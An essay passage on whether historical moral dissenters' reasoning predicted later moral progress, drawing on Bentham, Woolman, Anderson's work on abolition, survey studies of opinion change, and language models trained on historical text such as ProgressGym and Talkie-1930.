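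The analogy also does not cover errors that everyone shares, because simplicity only helps with errors that point in different directions. If nearly all educated men in 1785 thought that men should govern women, "men should govern" was a simple principle that fitted their intuitions perfectly. Karnofsky therefore needs his claim that we can recognise which principles are least distorted, and recognising them depends on judgement rather than simplicity.

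He is also cautious about how far to apply such a system. He uses it for questions such as where to give money, but keeps separate personal rules against deceiving people and breaking promises.

Greene has a different account of when to distrust intuition. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Gut reactions are the automatic settings, which work quickly and well in familiar situations. Reasoning is the manual mode, which is slower but can handle unfamiliar situations. Greene thinks that gut reactions are fairly good at stopping people from being selfish within their own group but bad at settling disputes between groups with different moral outlooks.

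In the talk *Deep Pragmatism*, Greene (2013) gives experimental evidence for both halves. In one game, four players each receive some money and can pay it into a common pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. The group does best if everyone pays in, but each player does best by keeping their own money. Greene, David Rand and Martin Nowak found that people who decided quickly paid in more, and that time pressure made people more generous. However, 21 laboratories repeated the time-pressure experiment in 2017 and found almost no effect across all participants.

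Greene's student Jay Musen studied the other half. He asked people to imagine that they were on holiday in a poor country when a typhoon struck, and that they could donate to the relief effort. More than 60 per cent said they would have an obligation to help. When they instead imagined hearing about the disaster from a friend who was on holiday there, only about half as many said so. The victims' need and the effect of a donation were the same in both versions. It is hard to see why being nearby should matter so much.

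This kind of evidence gives us a reason to check our intuitions about strangers, but much less reason to adopt utilitarianism. *Joshua Greene's Moral Tribes Reviewed by Thomas Nagel* places Greene among writers who doubt common-sense morality because of how it evolved and who turn to utilitarianism for something better. But the belief that everyone's happiness counts equally also has a history, and many people hold it because it seems right. We need an argument that it is less distorted than the beliefs it would replace.

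Greene's historical argument has a similar weakness. He writes that Bentham and Mill could not oppose slavery by appealing to God, because slaveholders thought God was on their side, or to slaves' rights, because those rights were disputed. He says they instead asked whether slavery produced more misery than happiness. But the Quakers did appeal to God, and they persuaded a slaveholding community to give up its slaves. Slavery's effect on happiness was also disputed, since its defenders often claimed that slaves lived better than free labourers in Europe.

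In *Enlightenment now*, Pinker (2018) applies Greene's account to the speed of reform. He argues that women's legal equality and gay marriage quickly overturned centuries of precedent because only custom and intuition supported the old rules. That may explain the last stage of reform, but by 1785 Bentham had already looked for better reasons for the sodomy law and found none, and Parliament kept the law for most of the next two centuries.

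### Conclusions that went against the thinker

If reasoning really produces someone's conclusions, it should sometimes lead them to ones they would rather not accept. Their conclusions should also change when they learn that a fact they relied on is false. Historians can look for evidence of both.

Bentham's essay on sodomy is the best case among the utilitarians. If his distaste was sincere, his conclusion went against it, and publishing it could have ruined him. But he had resented the Church of England since he was a student at Oxford, where he had to declare his belief in its articles of faith, and he enjoyed showing that its teachings made people unhappy. That gave him some motive to reach the conclusion despite his distaste.

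The essay does worse on the other sign, because Bentham reversed his argument about population without changing his conclusion after Malthus persuaded him that a smaller population was a good thing. This suggests that he would have found an answer on population whatever the facts were. It doesn't prove that he was rationalising, since his main argument was always that the acts hurt nobody.

Las Casas shows both signs more clearly. He gave up his Native workers at his own expense, and he turned against the African slave trade once he learned how the Portuguese had really acquired the captives. Nothing else in his situation seems to explain why he changed his mind so late in life.

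Woolman also acted against his interest. He earned money by writing legal documents for his neighbours, but eventually refused to draw up wills that left slaves to the owner's heirs. His unease about the bill of sale came years before he set out his arguments. In Bentham's case, that order would suggest that the argument was an afterthought, but Woolman's method was supposed to begin with unease of this kind. This makes it hard to separate his method from his temperament, because the method gives no starting point to someone who feels nothing while writing a bill of sale.

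The utilitarians' record is worse where the right answer went against their own interests. Mill defended the rule of the company that paid him. Bentham trusted a private contractor to run his prison when he hoped to be the contractor, and he excused eating meat with an argument that his own theory doesn't support. These are only a few cases, and each man had other reasons for his view. But they fit a gap in the harm test, which corrects for disgust but not for people's own convenience, the first distortion on Karnofsky's list. Woolman's habit of asking whether he was profiting from someone else's suffering would have helped with all three.

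## Evidence from movements and opinion surveys

Letters and notebooks can show how Bentham or Woolman thought, but hardly any of the millions of people who eventually stopped believing that slavery was acceptable wrote down why. Historians and social scientists have studied changes in public opinion like this one through campaign records, petitions to Parliament and, for recent decades, opinion polls. Some conclude that the dissenters' kind of reasoning had little to do with these changes.

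### Anderson's case against the armchair

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, studied the American dispute between white abolitionists and slavery's defenders in *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015). She argues that the standard methods of moral philosophy mostly failed to change the defenders' minds.

Abolitionists appealed to general principles such as the Golden Rule and the equality of all people before God. Slaveholders accepted these principles but disputed what followed from them. In 1822 Richard Furman, a Baptist minister in South Carolina, replied that a father may want his son to obey him, but nobody infers that the father must obey the son. Asking slaveholders to imagine themselves as slaves failed for a similar reason. A man who thought that Black people were suited to servitude could imagine being such a person and conclude that he would want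 only a kind master.

Reflective equilibrium did no better, because slavery's defenders could make their view consistent with passages of the Bible, the authority of husbands over wives and a belief in white superiority. Many white abolitionists shared some of these beliefs, so consistency alone did not clearly favour abolition.

In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, a podcast interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson describes what she thinks worked better. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to become slaves. Anderson calls this "incredibly powerful evidence" against the slaveholders, who wrote at length that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Slaves also broke tools, left plantations without passes and published accounts of their lives, while abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted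 sugar. She calls all this "contention", meaning complaining about the rules, demanding new ones and making it hard for life to go on as usual.

Powerful people tend to mistake their own interests for what is right, and they can ignore a critic who has no way to disturb them. Anderson compares contention to the double-blind trial, which protects medical researchers from wishful thinking. Neither method guarantees a true conclusion, but both give people more reason to trust their results.

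According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Anderson opens a lecture with John Newton, the author of the hymn "Amazing Grace". Newton was already deeply religious when he captained slave ships, and he had no scruples about it. He came to see it with horror only after abolitionists began to challenge the trade. Woolman felt uneasy about writing a single bill of sale, but Newton was probably the more typical Christian.

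Anderson also uses Condorcet, whose record looked at least as good as Bentham's, to show that someone can condemn slavery and still reason about it with a bias. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, but he would have kept most people born into slavery enslaved for decades to avoid ruining their owners or the economy. If the law violated the rights of both groups, it is hard to see why only the slaves should wait. Condorcet demanded votes for women in 1790, when they were no more realistic than immediate emancipation, so a defender can't easily explain the delay as realism about what slave owners would accept.

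### Free labour in Jamaica

Anderson's other method is the "experiment in living", a phrase from Mill. A society changes the rules for how people treat one another, and then everyone finds out whether they can accept the results. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) she treats the end of slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as three such experiments.

In Jamaica, planters predicted that freed people would not work without the whip. Parliament's Emancipation Act took effect in 1834 and turned most slaves into "apprentices". According to EuropeNow's *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*, field workers had to keep working 40 and a half hours a week without pay until 1840, and skilled and domestic workers had to serve until 1838. Field workers could sell the rest of their usual working time, a little over 30 hours a week. The slave owners also received £20 million.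 Enslaved people had almost no say in this first version of freedom.

Freed people changed the system by resisting it. In 1837 James Williams, a Jamaican apprentice of about 18, published an account of magistrates who had apprentices flogged and put on a treadmill. An official inquiry confirmed most of what he said, and British campaigners used it to demand an end to the system. The colonies freed all apprentices in August 1838, which was two years earlier than planned for field workers. Many freed people then left the plantations to farm their own land, and others refused the wages that planters offered. Anderson concludes that in all three countries freed people won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them because of moral argument alone. She also thinks their part in shaping the new system partly corrected white people's racist beliefs about them.

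But observers disagreed about whether the experiment had succeeded. Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half. According to *The Experiment and Its Challenges* (Gabriel, 2023), the British West Indian economies faltered in the 1840s, and American abolitionists had to reconsider a strict ideology of free labour. The essayist Thomas Carlyle wrote in 1849 that emancipation had failed because Black Jamaicans would not work for the planters, and Mill answered him the next year. The fall in sugar output supports Carlyle's view, but the freed people's lives had greatly improved. To learn from the results, people first had to agree on whose lives counted, which the two sides had disputed from the start.

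The dates are also a problem for Anderson's argument. Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833, before the Jamaican experiment began, so free labour in the West Indies may have persuaded some Americans but can't have influenced that vote. Guelzo, reviewing the historian Seymour Drescher's work on abolition, notes that two earlier experiments, in Haiti and Sierra Leone, had been discouraging. Drescher argues that British abolitionists acted on their beliefs, against most of the available economic evidence.

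### One institution, and victims who cannot protest

Anderson draws her general conclusions mainly from one case, the abolition of slavery, and even there protest had mixed effects. In August 1831 Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia. The state's legislators then debated gradual abolition, rejected it and passed harsher laws against Black people. That December, as many as 60,000 slaves in Jamaica joined a strike that became a revolt. The authorities executed more than 300 people, but Parliament abolished slavery within two years. Slaveholders dominated the legislature in Virginia but were a minority in London. Slavery in the American South ended only through war, so it is hard to say that contention persuaded the slaveholders there.

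Argument sometimes changed a slaveholder's mind. William Henry Brisbane came from a South Carolina slaveholding family and edited a Baptist newspaper that attacked abolitionists. Furman University's *Furman's Legacy of Slavery* says that he turned against slavery after he tried and failed to refute Francis Wayland, an antislavery Baptist educator. On 1 January 1863, he read the Emancipation Proclamation aloud to a crowd of freed people near Beaufort, in the district where he was born. One convert does not refute a claim about slaveholders in general, but Brisbane had a great deal to lose, and he changed his mind because he took the other side's argument seriously enough to try to answer it.

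A further objection is that some victims cannot organise. If nothing but the victims' own resistance could correct people's biases, the law would never protect animals or small children. Yet Parliament acted against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and in 1833 it barred most textile mills from employing children under nine. Anderson could reply that other people did protest on their behalf, but these advocates could not report the suffering from experience, as James Williams could.

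For animals, behavior is a partial substitute. Researchers have found that caged hens about to lay will push through heavy doors to reach a nest, which shows what a hen wants much as an escape showed what a slave wanted. Future people can leave no such evidence, so anyone who wants to know what we owe them has to rely on the methods Anderson trusts least.

### Finding an answer and persuading others

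Most of Anderson's evidence concerns how a society comes to accept that slavery is wrong. Someone judging a present-day practice has a different problem, which is how to find the right answer. The four Germantown protesters used the Golden Rule and reached the right answer in 1688. They failed to persuade their neighbours with it, but that does not show that the protesters were wrong to rely on it.

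Anderson would not separate the two problems so sharply. She holds that moral principles are those that everyone could agree to live by together. On this view, when hundreds of thousands of people refuse to accept slavery, their refusal is strong evidence that slavery is wrong. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), the summary of a later talk, she proposes judging a moral change by the process that led to it. If people changed their views by learning something or by reducing their biases, we have a reason to think the change was progress, without assuming in advance which view is right.

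This is an attractive way round the calibration problem. But while contention makes an objection hard to ignore, other people still have to judge whether the objection is a good one. Slaveholders also refused to accept the other side's rules, in large numbers and despite heavy losses. Anderson discounts their refusal because power had biased them, which is reasonable. But campaigners without power can be wrong too. Women who could not vote did much of the work of the American temperance movement. They marched, prayed in saloons and disrupted business, and the result was Prohibition.

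Anderson's strongest evidence fits easily into Bentham's harm test. Slaveholders claimed that slaves were content, and the steady flow of people escaping north showed that this was false. Bentham asks for this kind of factual check in his third step. He does not specify in the test who is likely to have the evidence, and Anderson shows that it often comes from the people a practice hurts. Condorcet's gradualism is her best evidence about finding answers, because he was a careful thinker who had no slaves to ask, and he got an important part of the answer wrong.

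### Why the 1780s

A mass campaign began only a century after the Germantown protest, which is strange if reasoning drove the change. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes that for most of the 18th century, Britons who thought about the slave trade at all would have considered it an unalterable fact. In the late 1780s a small group of activists in London began to campaign against it, and within a few years they had enormous public support.

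Brown, the historian cited earlier on the Quakers, attributes the timing mainly to the American Revolution. Each side used slavery to embarrass the other. Samuel Johnson asked in 1775 why "the loudest yelps for liberty" came from slave drivers, and Americans blamed Britain for bringing the slaves. Britain also lost many of its slaveholding colonies, and the war left Britons worried about the character of their empire. Attacking the slave trade became a way to show that Britain deserved to be called a free and Christian nation. The title of Brown's book, *Moral Capital*, refers to the credit people can earn by taking a moral stand.

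Brown also argues that abolition might never have happened. As 80,000 Hours summarises his reasoning, people in many civilisations questioned slavery, and slaves often attacked it, but a lasting and successful moral campaign against it arose only once. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent campaigns. Wang Mang, who took the Chinese throne in AD 9, banned the sale of slaves but had to withdraw the ban three years later. The other campaigns of the late 18th century do not look independent. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777 and Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, both during the American Revolution, and the French antislavery society of 1788 modelled itself on the one in London.

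We can't learn much from one success about how likely success was, especially because Britain's example and navy then spread abolition so widely that a later independent movement had little chance to appear. Still, MacAskill found this history convincing enough to make abolition a central example of contingency in *What We Owe the Future*. That is a problem for his 2018 argument. If Woolman's vindication depended on the politics of a war that began after his death, then a hit rate measures political luck as well as good reasoning. Someone who reasoned just as well about another subject but didn't have that luck would count as a failure.

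### Who signed the petitions

Abolition also coincided with the Industrial Revolution, and economists and historians have long argued about the connection. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) tested whether the 9,134 parishes in their data petitioned more as they industrialised, using about 12,000 petitions against the slave trade and slavery that British towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833.

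Figueroa and Fouka compared each parish with itself over time, because factory towns and farming villages differed in many ways besides industry. They measured industrialisation by multiplying a fixed local feature by a national trend. One measure combined underground coal, whose location could not have depended on local opinion of slavery, with England's growing coal consumption. Another combined the presence of a 15th-century water mill with the growth of industrial output. Rich places might have built more mills in the Middle Ages, so Figueroa and Fouka also predicted mill locations from the flow of water and the slope of the land.

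All these approaches linked industrialisation with more antislavery petitions. Manufacturers were also the largest group among signatories with known occupations on a surviving Manchester petition of 1806, and they tended to sign earlier than others. Among prominent men who had reached adulthood by 1787, manufacturers were more likely than other groups to join the antislavery society, and they gave it more money. Being a Quaker was the only stronger predictor of membership.

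Figueroa and Fouka explain this with a model in which people campaign for a change if they favour it, lose little by it and have enough power to campaign. Parliament in 1833 gave them a chance to separate these conditions:

| Members of Parliament | Share linked to slave ownership | Position on abolition in 1833 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | One member | Strongly in favour |
| Nobility | 7% | Somewhat less supportive than others |
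| Gentry | 15% | Fairly neutral |
| Merchants | 30% | Fairly neutral |

If money alone had decided their votes, we would expect the nobility to have supported abolition more than the merchants did. Speeches help explain why they did not. Figueroa and Fouka counted words connected with harm and fairness, and with loyalty and authority. Manufacturers talked more in terms of harm and fairness, even when the subject was not slavery, and aristocrats did so less than other members. Figueroa and Fouka found no evidence that manufacturers voted for abolition because they expected to profit from free trade.

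Industrialising parishes sent Parliament more petitions in general, including ones for parliamentary reform and the rights of religious minorities, so the link between industry and petitions is less specific to slavery than it first appears. Part of the effect may come from these places becoming better at organising. That is consistent with the model, in which industry gave power to people who already had certain values. But it means the study explains how abolitionists became strong enough to win much better than it explains why they thought slavery was wrong.

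The lesson for the track record argument is that the same reasons affected different people very differently. By 1833 about one in five British men over the age of 15 had signed a petition against slavery. Most of these men owned no slaves and could follow the argument without giving anything up. The Quakers of Pennsylvania and Barbados had shown the same pattern earlier, on a much smaller scale.

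### Which opinions gain ground

Figueroa and Fouka based their word counts on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few kinds. Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and their colleagues at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm have used the same theory to explain why some opinions spread. They start from the finding that nearly everyone cares about harm, fairness and liberty, while loyalty, authority and purity matter much more to conservatives than to liberals. An opinion that people can defend by appealing to harm or fairness therefore has more potential converts.

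To measure this, the researchers ask people a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty. Each person then goes through a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", and ticks those that support their own answer and those that the other side would use. For each argument about harm, fairness or liberty, the researchers subtract the share of people who think it supports "no" from the share who think it supports "yes". The average of these differences is the argument advantage of "yes", which runs from −1 to 1. If 70 per cent of people thought an argument supported gay marriage and 10 per cent thought it supported the opposite view, the difference for that argument would be 0.6.

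People largely agree about which arguments support which side, even when they disagree about the issue. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) compared Americans and Britons using eight kinds of concern. Later work found nearly identical scores in Greece and the United States.

A simple model shows how such an advantage could move a whole society. At each step, a person has a small chance *d* of hearing an argument for somebody else's opinion. If it differs from their own, a conservative switches with probability *s* whichever side the argument supports. A liberal switches to the favoured opinion with probability *s*, but away from it with only (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage. Suppose that both groups start evenly split. After one step the favoured opinion has gained *dsa*/4 among liberals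 and nothing among conservatives. From then on, conservatives hear it more often than its rival, and its share among them changes by

*dsq*(*l* − *c*)

where *q* is the proportion of liberals in the population, and *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion. Conservatives follow the liberals even though harm arguments have no special effect on them.

Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that the group's 2019 study covered 74 issues, using 44 years of American polls. Opinions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness gained ground, and the best supported gained fastest. Opinion on same-sex marriage moved quickly because supporters appealed to fairness and opponents to authority and purity. Opinion moved more slowly on euthanasia and on banning pornography, where both sides had strong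 arguments.

*Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) reported a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and trend across 35 policies (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) then tested the theory on 33 issues, using surveys from 94 societies, and reported a correlation of 0.63 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.83). Opinions that people could defend mainly by appealing to loyalty, authority and purity tended to lose support.

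Opinion changed fastest on homosexuality. Over ten years, the odds that a person would call it justifiable rose by a factor of about 1.9. In a country where 30 per cent of people thought so at first, this would raise the figure to about 45 per cent.

### Forecasting opinion

A theory that fits past trends might have been adjusted to fit them, so the group also published forecasts. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) used argument advantage to predict answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. It compared these forecasts with two simpler ones, one that extended each opinion's past trend and one that assumed no change.

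| Forecast | Error using argument advantage | Error using past trends | Error assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 opinion, from data up to 2010 (63 opinions) | 4.5 points | 5.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 2021 opinion, mostly from data up to 2018 (60 opinions) | 5.4 points | 5.4 points | 5.7 points |

These are typical errors in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared error. The researchers made the 2018 forecasts after the fact, which makes their apparent accuracy less impressive. People also rated the arguments long after 2010, when they could already see which side was winning, and this may have influenced their ratings. The 2021 forecasts were a proper test because the researchers registered them before the data came out.

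The forecasts narrowly passed the test, beating the assumption of no change but doing no better than extending past trends. They got the direction of change right for 68 per cent of the opinions, compared with 60 per cent for past trends. The test was difficult because the pandemic had moved the survey online and cut the response rate from 60 to 17 per cent. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol had also shifted opinion on policing and free speech. After the researchers removed 14 opinions connected with these events, their forecasts got the direction right 76 per cent of the time and beat past trends. But they chose that analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence. Their published forecasts run to 2030, and longer periods should test the theory better.

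Even a good forecast would not show that arguments caused the change. Wealth might make people care less about authority and purity, and opinion would then move the same way without any arguments. Two other studies look at persuasion more closely. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, found that liberals who often discussed politics held more liberal moral opinions than liberals who seldom did, while conservatives showed no such pattern. The model predicts this difference, though people with firm opinions may also choose to talk about politics more. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments about harm and fairness were generally more persuasive, especially to liberals. Earlier experiments of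 this kind had mixed results.

The theory also doesn't easily explain why slavery lasted so long. It treats the arguments on each side as fixed and predicts that the better-supported opinion will spread steadily. If opposition to slavery had grown as fast as acceptance of homosexuality has recently, it would have gone from one person in a million to half the population in about 210 years, but slavery lasted for thousands of years. Something must have kept the arguments from circulating or from having any effect. The war that Brown points to and the factories that Figueroa and Fouka point to are plausible explanations of what finally changed.

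### What the surveys imply for Bentham's test

Bentham's harm test is a rough guide to which opinions have an argument advantage. People who use it consider who suffers and set aside disgust, which is the main source of arguments from purity. The surveys therefore suggest that these people will tend to hold views that later become more popular. But they also suggest that this happens because arguments about harm and fairness appeal to more kinds of people. A dissenter who relies on such arguments is therefore more likely to be vindicated by later opinion, whether or not the dissenter is right.

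The survey measure also leaves out most of what makes Bentham's test demanding, because it records whether people think an argument about harm could support an opinion, not whether the harm is real. Montesquieu's claim that sodomy weakened men would have counted in the survey as an argument from harm, although Bentham checked it and rejected it. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes a study in which Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues found that people often use arguments about harm strategically in debates over women's bodies.

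The 33 issues in the global study are not 33 separate successes either. About half concern sex, marriage, gender roles or abortion, including most of those the theory predicted best. These are largely questions about whether to leave people alone, like Bentham's question about sodomy. The theory did worse where somebody needed protection or help. Arguments from harm and fairness favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising immigration made people worry about its social and economic effects, which their theory leaves out. The same arguments count heavily against parents beating their children, yet in the 35 countries with data, slightly more people came to think it can be justified. American opinion on spanking did move in the predicted direction, by about 12 points when the theory forecast about two.

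None of the 33 issues concerns animals. Judging by these surveys, someone who used the harm test in 1980 to argue that the law should stop punishing a harmless practice could expect public opinion to shift toward their view, but had much less reason to expect this if they used the test to ask people to give something up for a victim.

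## Language models trained on historical texts

Opinion polls go back less than a century, and nobody can ask the readers of 1785 a new question. Some researchers are trying to get around this with language models, programs that learn from a large body of text which words tend to follow others and can then answer questions in a similar way. A historical language model is trained only, or mainly, on text written before a chosen date. In principle, such a model could test the track record argument more fairly than any list of famous reformers. Researchers could choose the questions in advance, put them to a model trained on no text about the outcome, and count how many of its bold claims later generations accepted.

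### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, which they call the first framework for training AI systems on the history of moral change. They worry that AI systems will pick up today's moral errors and then reinforce them in their users. They want systems that can keep up with moral change or even anticipate it.

ProgressGym includes 38 gigabytes of text from between 1221 and 2022, almost all of it in English. It also includes 18 models that stand in for the people of each century. These are copies of Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, in two sizes for each of nine centuries, and each copy was trained further on the text of its century alone.

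To measure a model's values, Qiu and colleagues used 5,104 multiple-choice questions, such as whether it is more important to be a team player than to express oneself. They sorted the answers into 19 dimensions, so each model's values became a list of 19 numbers. They compared any two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*₁₉*b*₁₉) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

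Here |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. The similarity is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions.

An AI system then works through the centuries in order, on three tasks:

- **Follow.** The system has to match the values of each century as it arrives.
- **Predict.** It sees the same information but scores more for resembling later centuries.
- **Coevolve.** The model that stands in for people also learns from the AI system's answers, and the score depends on how closely those people come to resemble later centuries.

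The simplest method Qiu and colleagues tried retrains the system on each century's preferences. Their other methods train it on forecast preferences. For each question, the researchers record +1 if a century's model prefers one answer and −1 if it prefers the other, then extrapolate. If the 17th century gives −1 and the 18th gives +1, a straight line reaches +3 in the 19th, so the system trains on that preference three times. A more elaborate version fits a curve to three centuries and extrapolates two centuries ahead.

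| Task | Perfect score | Following only | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 |
| Predict | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| Coevolve | 45 | 36.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |

These scores come from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and usually did better than the other training method tested. Forecasting did not help on the task designed for it. With the other method, the curve predicted better than mere following, but that method sometimes damaged a model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call all these results exploratory.

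The high score for following also doesn't show that a system can track much change, because the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers on basic moral concerns. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the reason could also be that all the models started as Llama 3, which had already been trained on an enormous amount of modern text. The larger 13th-century model answered a question about God and the King by stating that "in many monarchies" people often consider the King to be appointed by God, which is how a modern encyclopedia would put it. Qiu and colleagues also used a modern model to clean the old texts and translate them into modern English. They acknowledge that their models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

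Even with perfect models of each century, the forecasts would miss what made the dissenters unusual. Suppose the models of the 15th, 16th and 17th centuries all accept slavery, giving +1 each time. Any line or curve fitted to those points stays at +1, so the forecast is that people will always accept slavery. The method can extend a change that has begun, but the Germantown protesters condemned slavery before most people had begun to change their minds. The data would also leave out their view, because it contains only one preference per question for each century, without reasons.

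Qiu and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about which direction is progress, so a high score measures agreement with whatever came next. They acknowledge that new moral concepts are much harder to forecast than the growth of existing ones, and suggest that AI systems capable of moral philosophy might help.

### Why imitating the past is not enough

Telling a modern model to write as if it were 1914 would be much cheaper than training one on historical texts, but Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, imitated the prose of that period poorly. They gave it passages from books of 1905 to 1914 and told it to continue in the same style. A second model, which they had trained to date English prose, placed most of the results in the 21st century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead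 of one did not help. A tiny model trained only on books of 1880 to 1914 wrote much less coherently but matched the period far better.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, came closer. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of GPT-4o on period passages, and the dating model then classified its prose as period writing. Human experts were fooled less often. Given four answers to the same question, they picked the real period passage 56 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent of the time. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation may require a model trained on period text from the start.

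Modern models have since become much better at imitating historical writing. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write a passage from a particular year, their dating model usually placed the result within four years of it. On tasks that required writing as a particular kind of person would have, it scored 71, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. It tended to caricature the period, using "thee" and "thou" too often and making women too pious.

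A caricature like this would distort a moral test because it exaggerates how different people in the past were from us. Even a perfect imitation would be useless for testing foresight, since GPT-6 was trained on accounts of what happened next. If it played a writer of 1850 who opposed slavery for good reasons, nobody could tell whether it had derived those reasons or reproduced them from its training data. Telling a modern model to ignore what it learned about later events does not reliably work.

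### Talkie-1930

The best-known historical language model trained from scratch is Talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. Its makers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright had expired on works published by then.

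Later text can get into such a collection when a library has the wrong date for a book, or when an old book comes with a modern introduction or footnotes. Modern software for turning scanned pages into text can also insert modern facts, so the Talkie team used older software, which makes many more spelling errors. They also built a filter that removes documents containing sequences of words that suggest later text.

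The filter missed some later text. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The released version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured how common such leakage is by asking several historical models about 1,744 events, some before and some after each model's cut-off date. The table gives the share of events about which each model produced correct information beyond what was in the question, whether or not it got the year right. TypewriterLM is their own model, and its figures are for one of its two conversational versions.

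| Model | Cut-off | Parameters | Events before cut-off | Events after cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The models recalled few events from after the cut-off, but the smaller models also recalled few from before it. A model that can hardly recall anything will show little leakage even if later text got into its training data. Talkie recalled about half of the earlier events, so its rate of 0.9 per cent after the cut-off is stronger evidence against leakage.

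Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to journals and other series that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. The library catalogue gave the year each series began, so later volumes passed the filter. One of these leaks concerned the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. A volume that mentions this law may well also contain later opinions about race, which are much harder to detect than dates. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could have entered their model without their test detecting them.

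A model can also pick up values while it is being trained to hold a conversation. The Talkie team began this stage with old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then used Claude, a modern model, to judge Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. Levine and colleagues admit that this inevitably influenced Talkie's behaviour, and the smaller version ended up answering in the style of a web listicle. Claude rated how well Talkie followed instructions, not whether its morals were sound, but it may still have given higher ratings to answers that sound reasonable today. A moral test should therefore include the base model, which has not been through this stage.

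### What date Talkie speaks from

Training a model on text up to 1930 does not give it the opinions of 1930. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tried Talkie before its release, asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860 (*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen 2026). Asked another question, it once named James Buchanan as the current president and Abraham Lincoln as his expected successor. When Breen asked about its age, job and home, Talkie usually described the kind of person who got into print: a man, often in London, with a job such as physician or journalist.

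Any claim that Talkie is ahead of its time should compare it with opinion at the end of 1930, when its training data stops. That data includes 65 years of text written after American abolition, so if Talkie condemned slavery in the voice of 1860, the answer could reflect later opinion even if it seemed to take a side in a live dispute.

The training text also includes the writings of dissenters, so a model could repeat their arguments without reasoning its way to them. A collection of this size probably contains Bentham's footnote on animals, for example. His essay on sodomy is a better test in this respect because it was still unpublished in 1930.

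### Tests of foresight so far

Levine and colleagues ran an early test of how well Talkie anticipates events. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times* and calculated how surprising the model found each one:

surprise = −log₂ Pr(description) / length of the description in bytes

Surprise is lower when the model assigns a description a higher probability. Average surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for several historical models using a different list of events, but no rise for a modern model.

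This is good evidence that the cut-off mostly works, but little evidence about whether the model has foresight. To test for foresight, researchers would also need plausible events that never happened. A model with foresight should assign higher probabilities to the real events than to the invented ones.

The Talkie team also tested whether a model trained on text from before computers could learn to program. Given a few examples in Python, it solved some very simple problems. In one case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such models can come up with inventions that postdate their training texts, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935.

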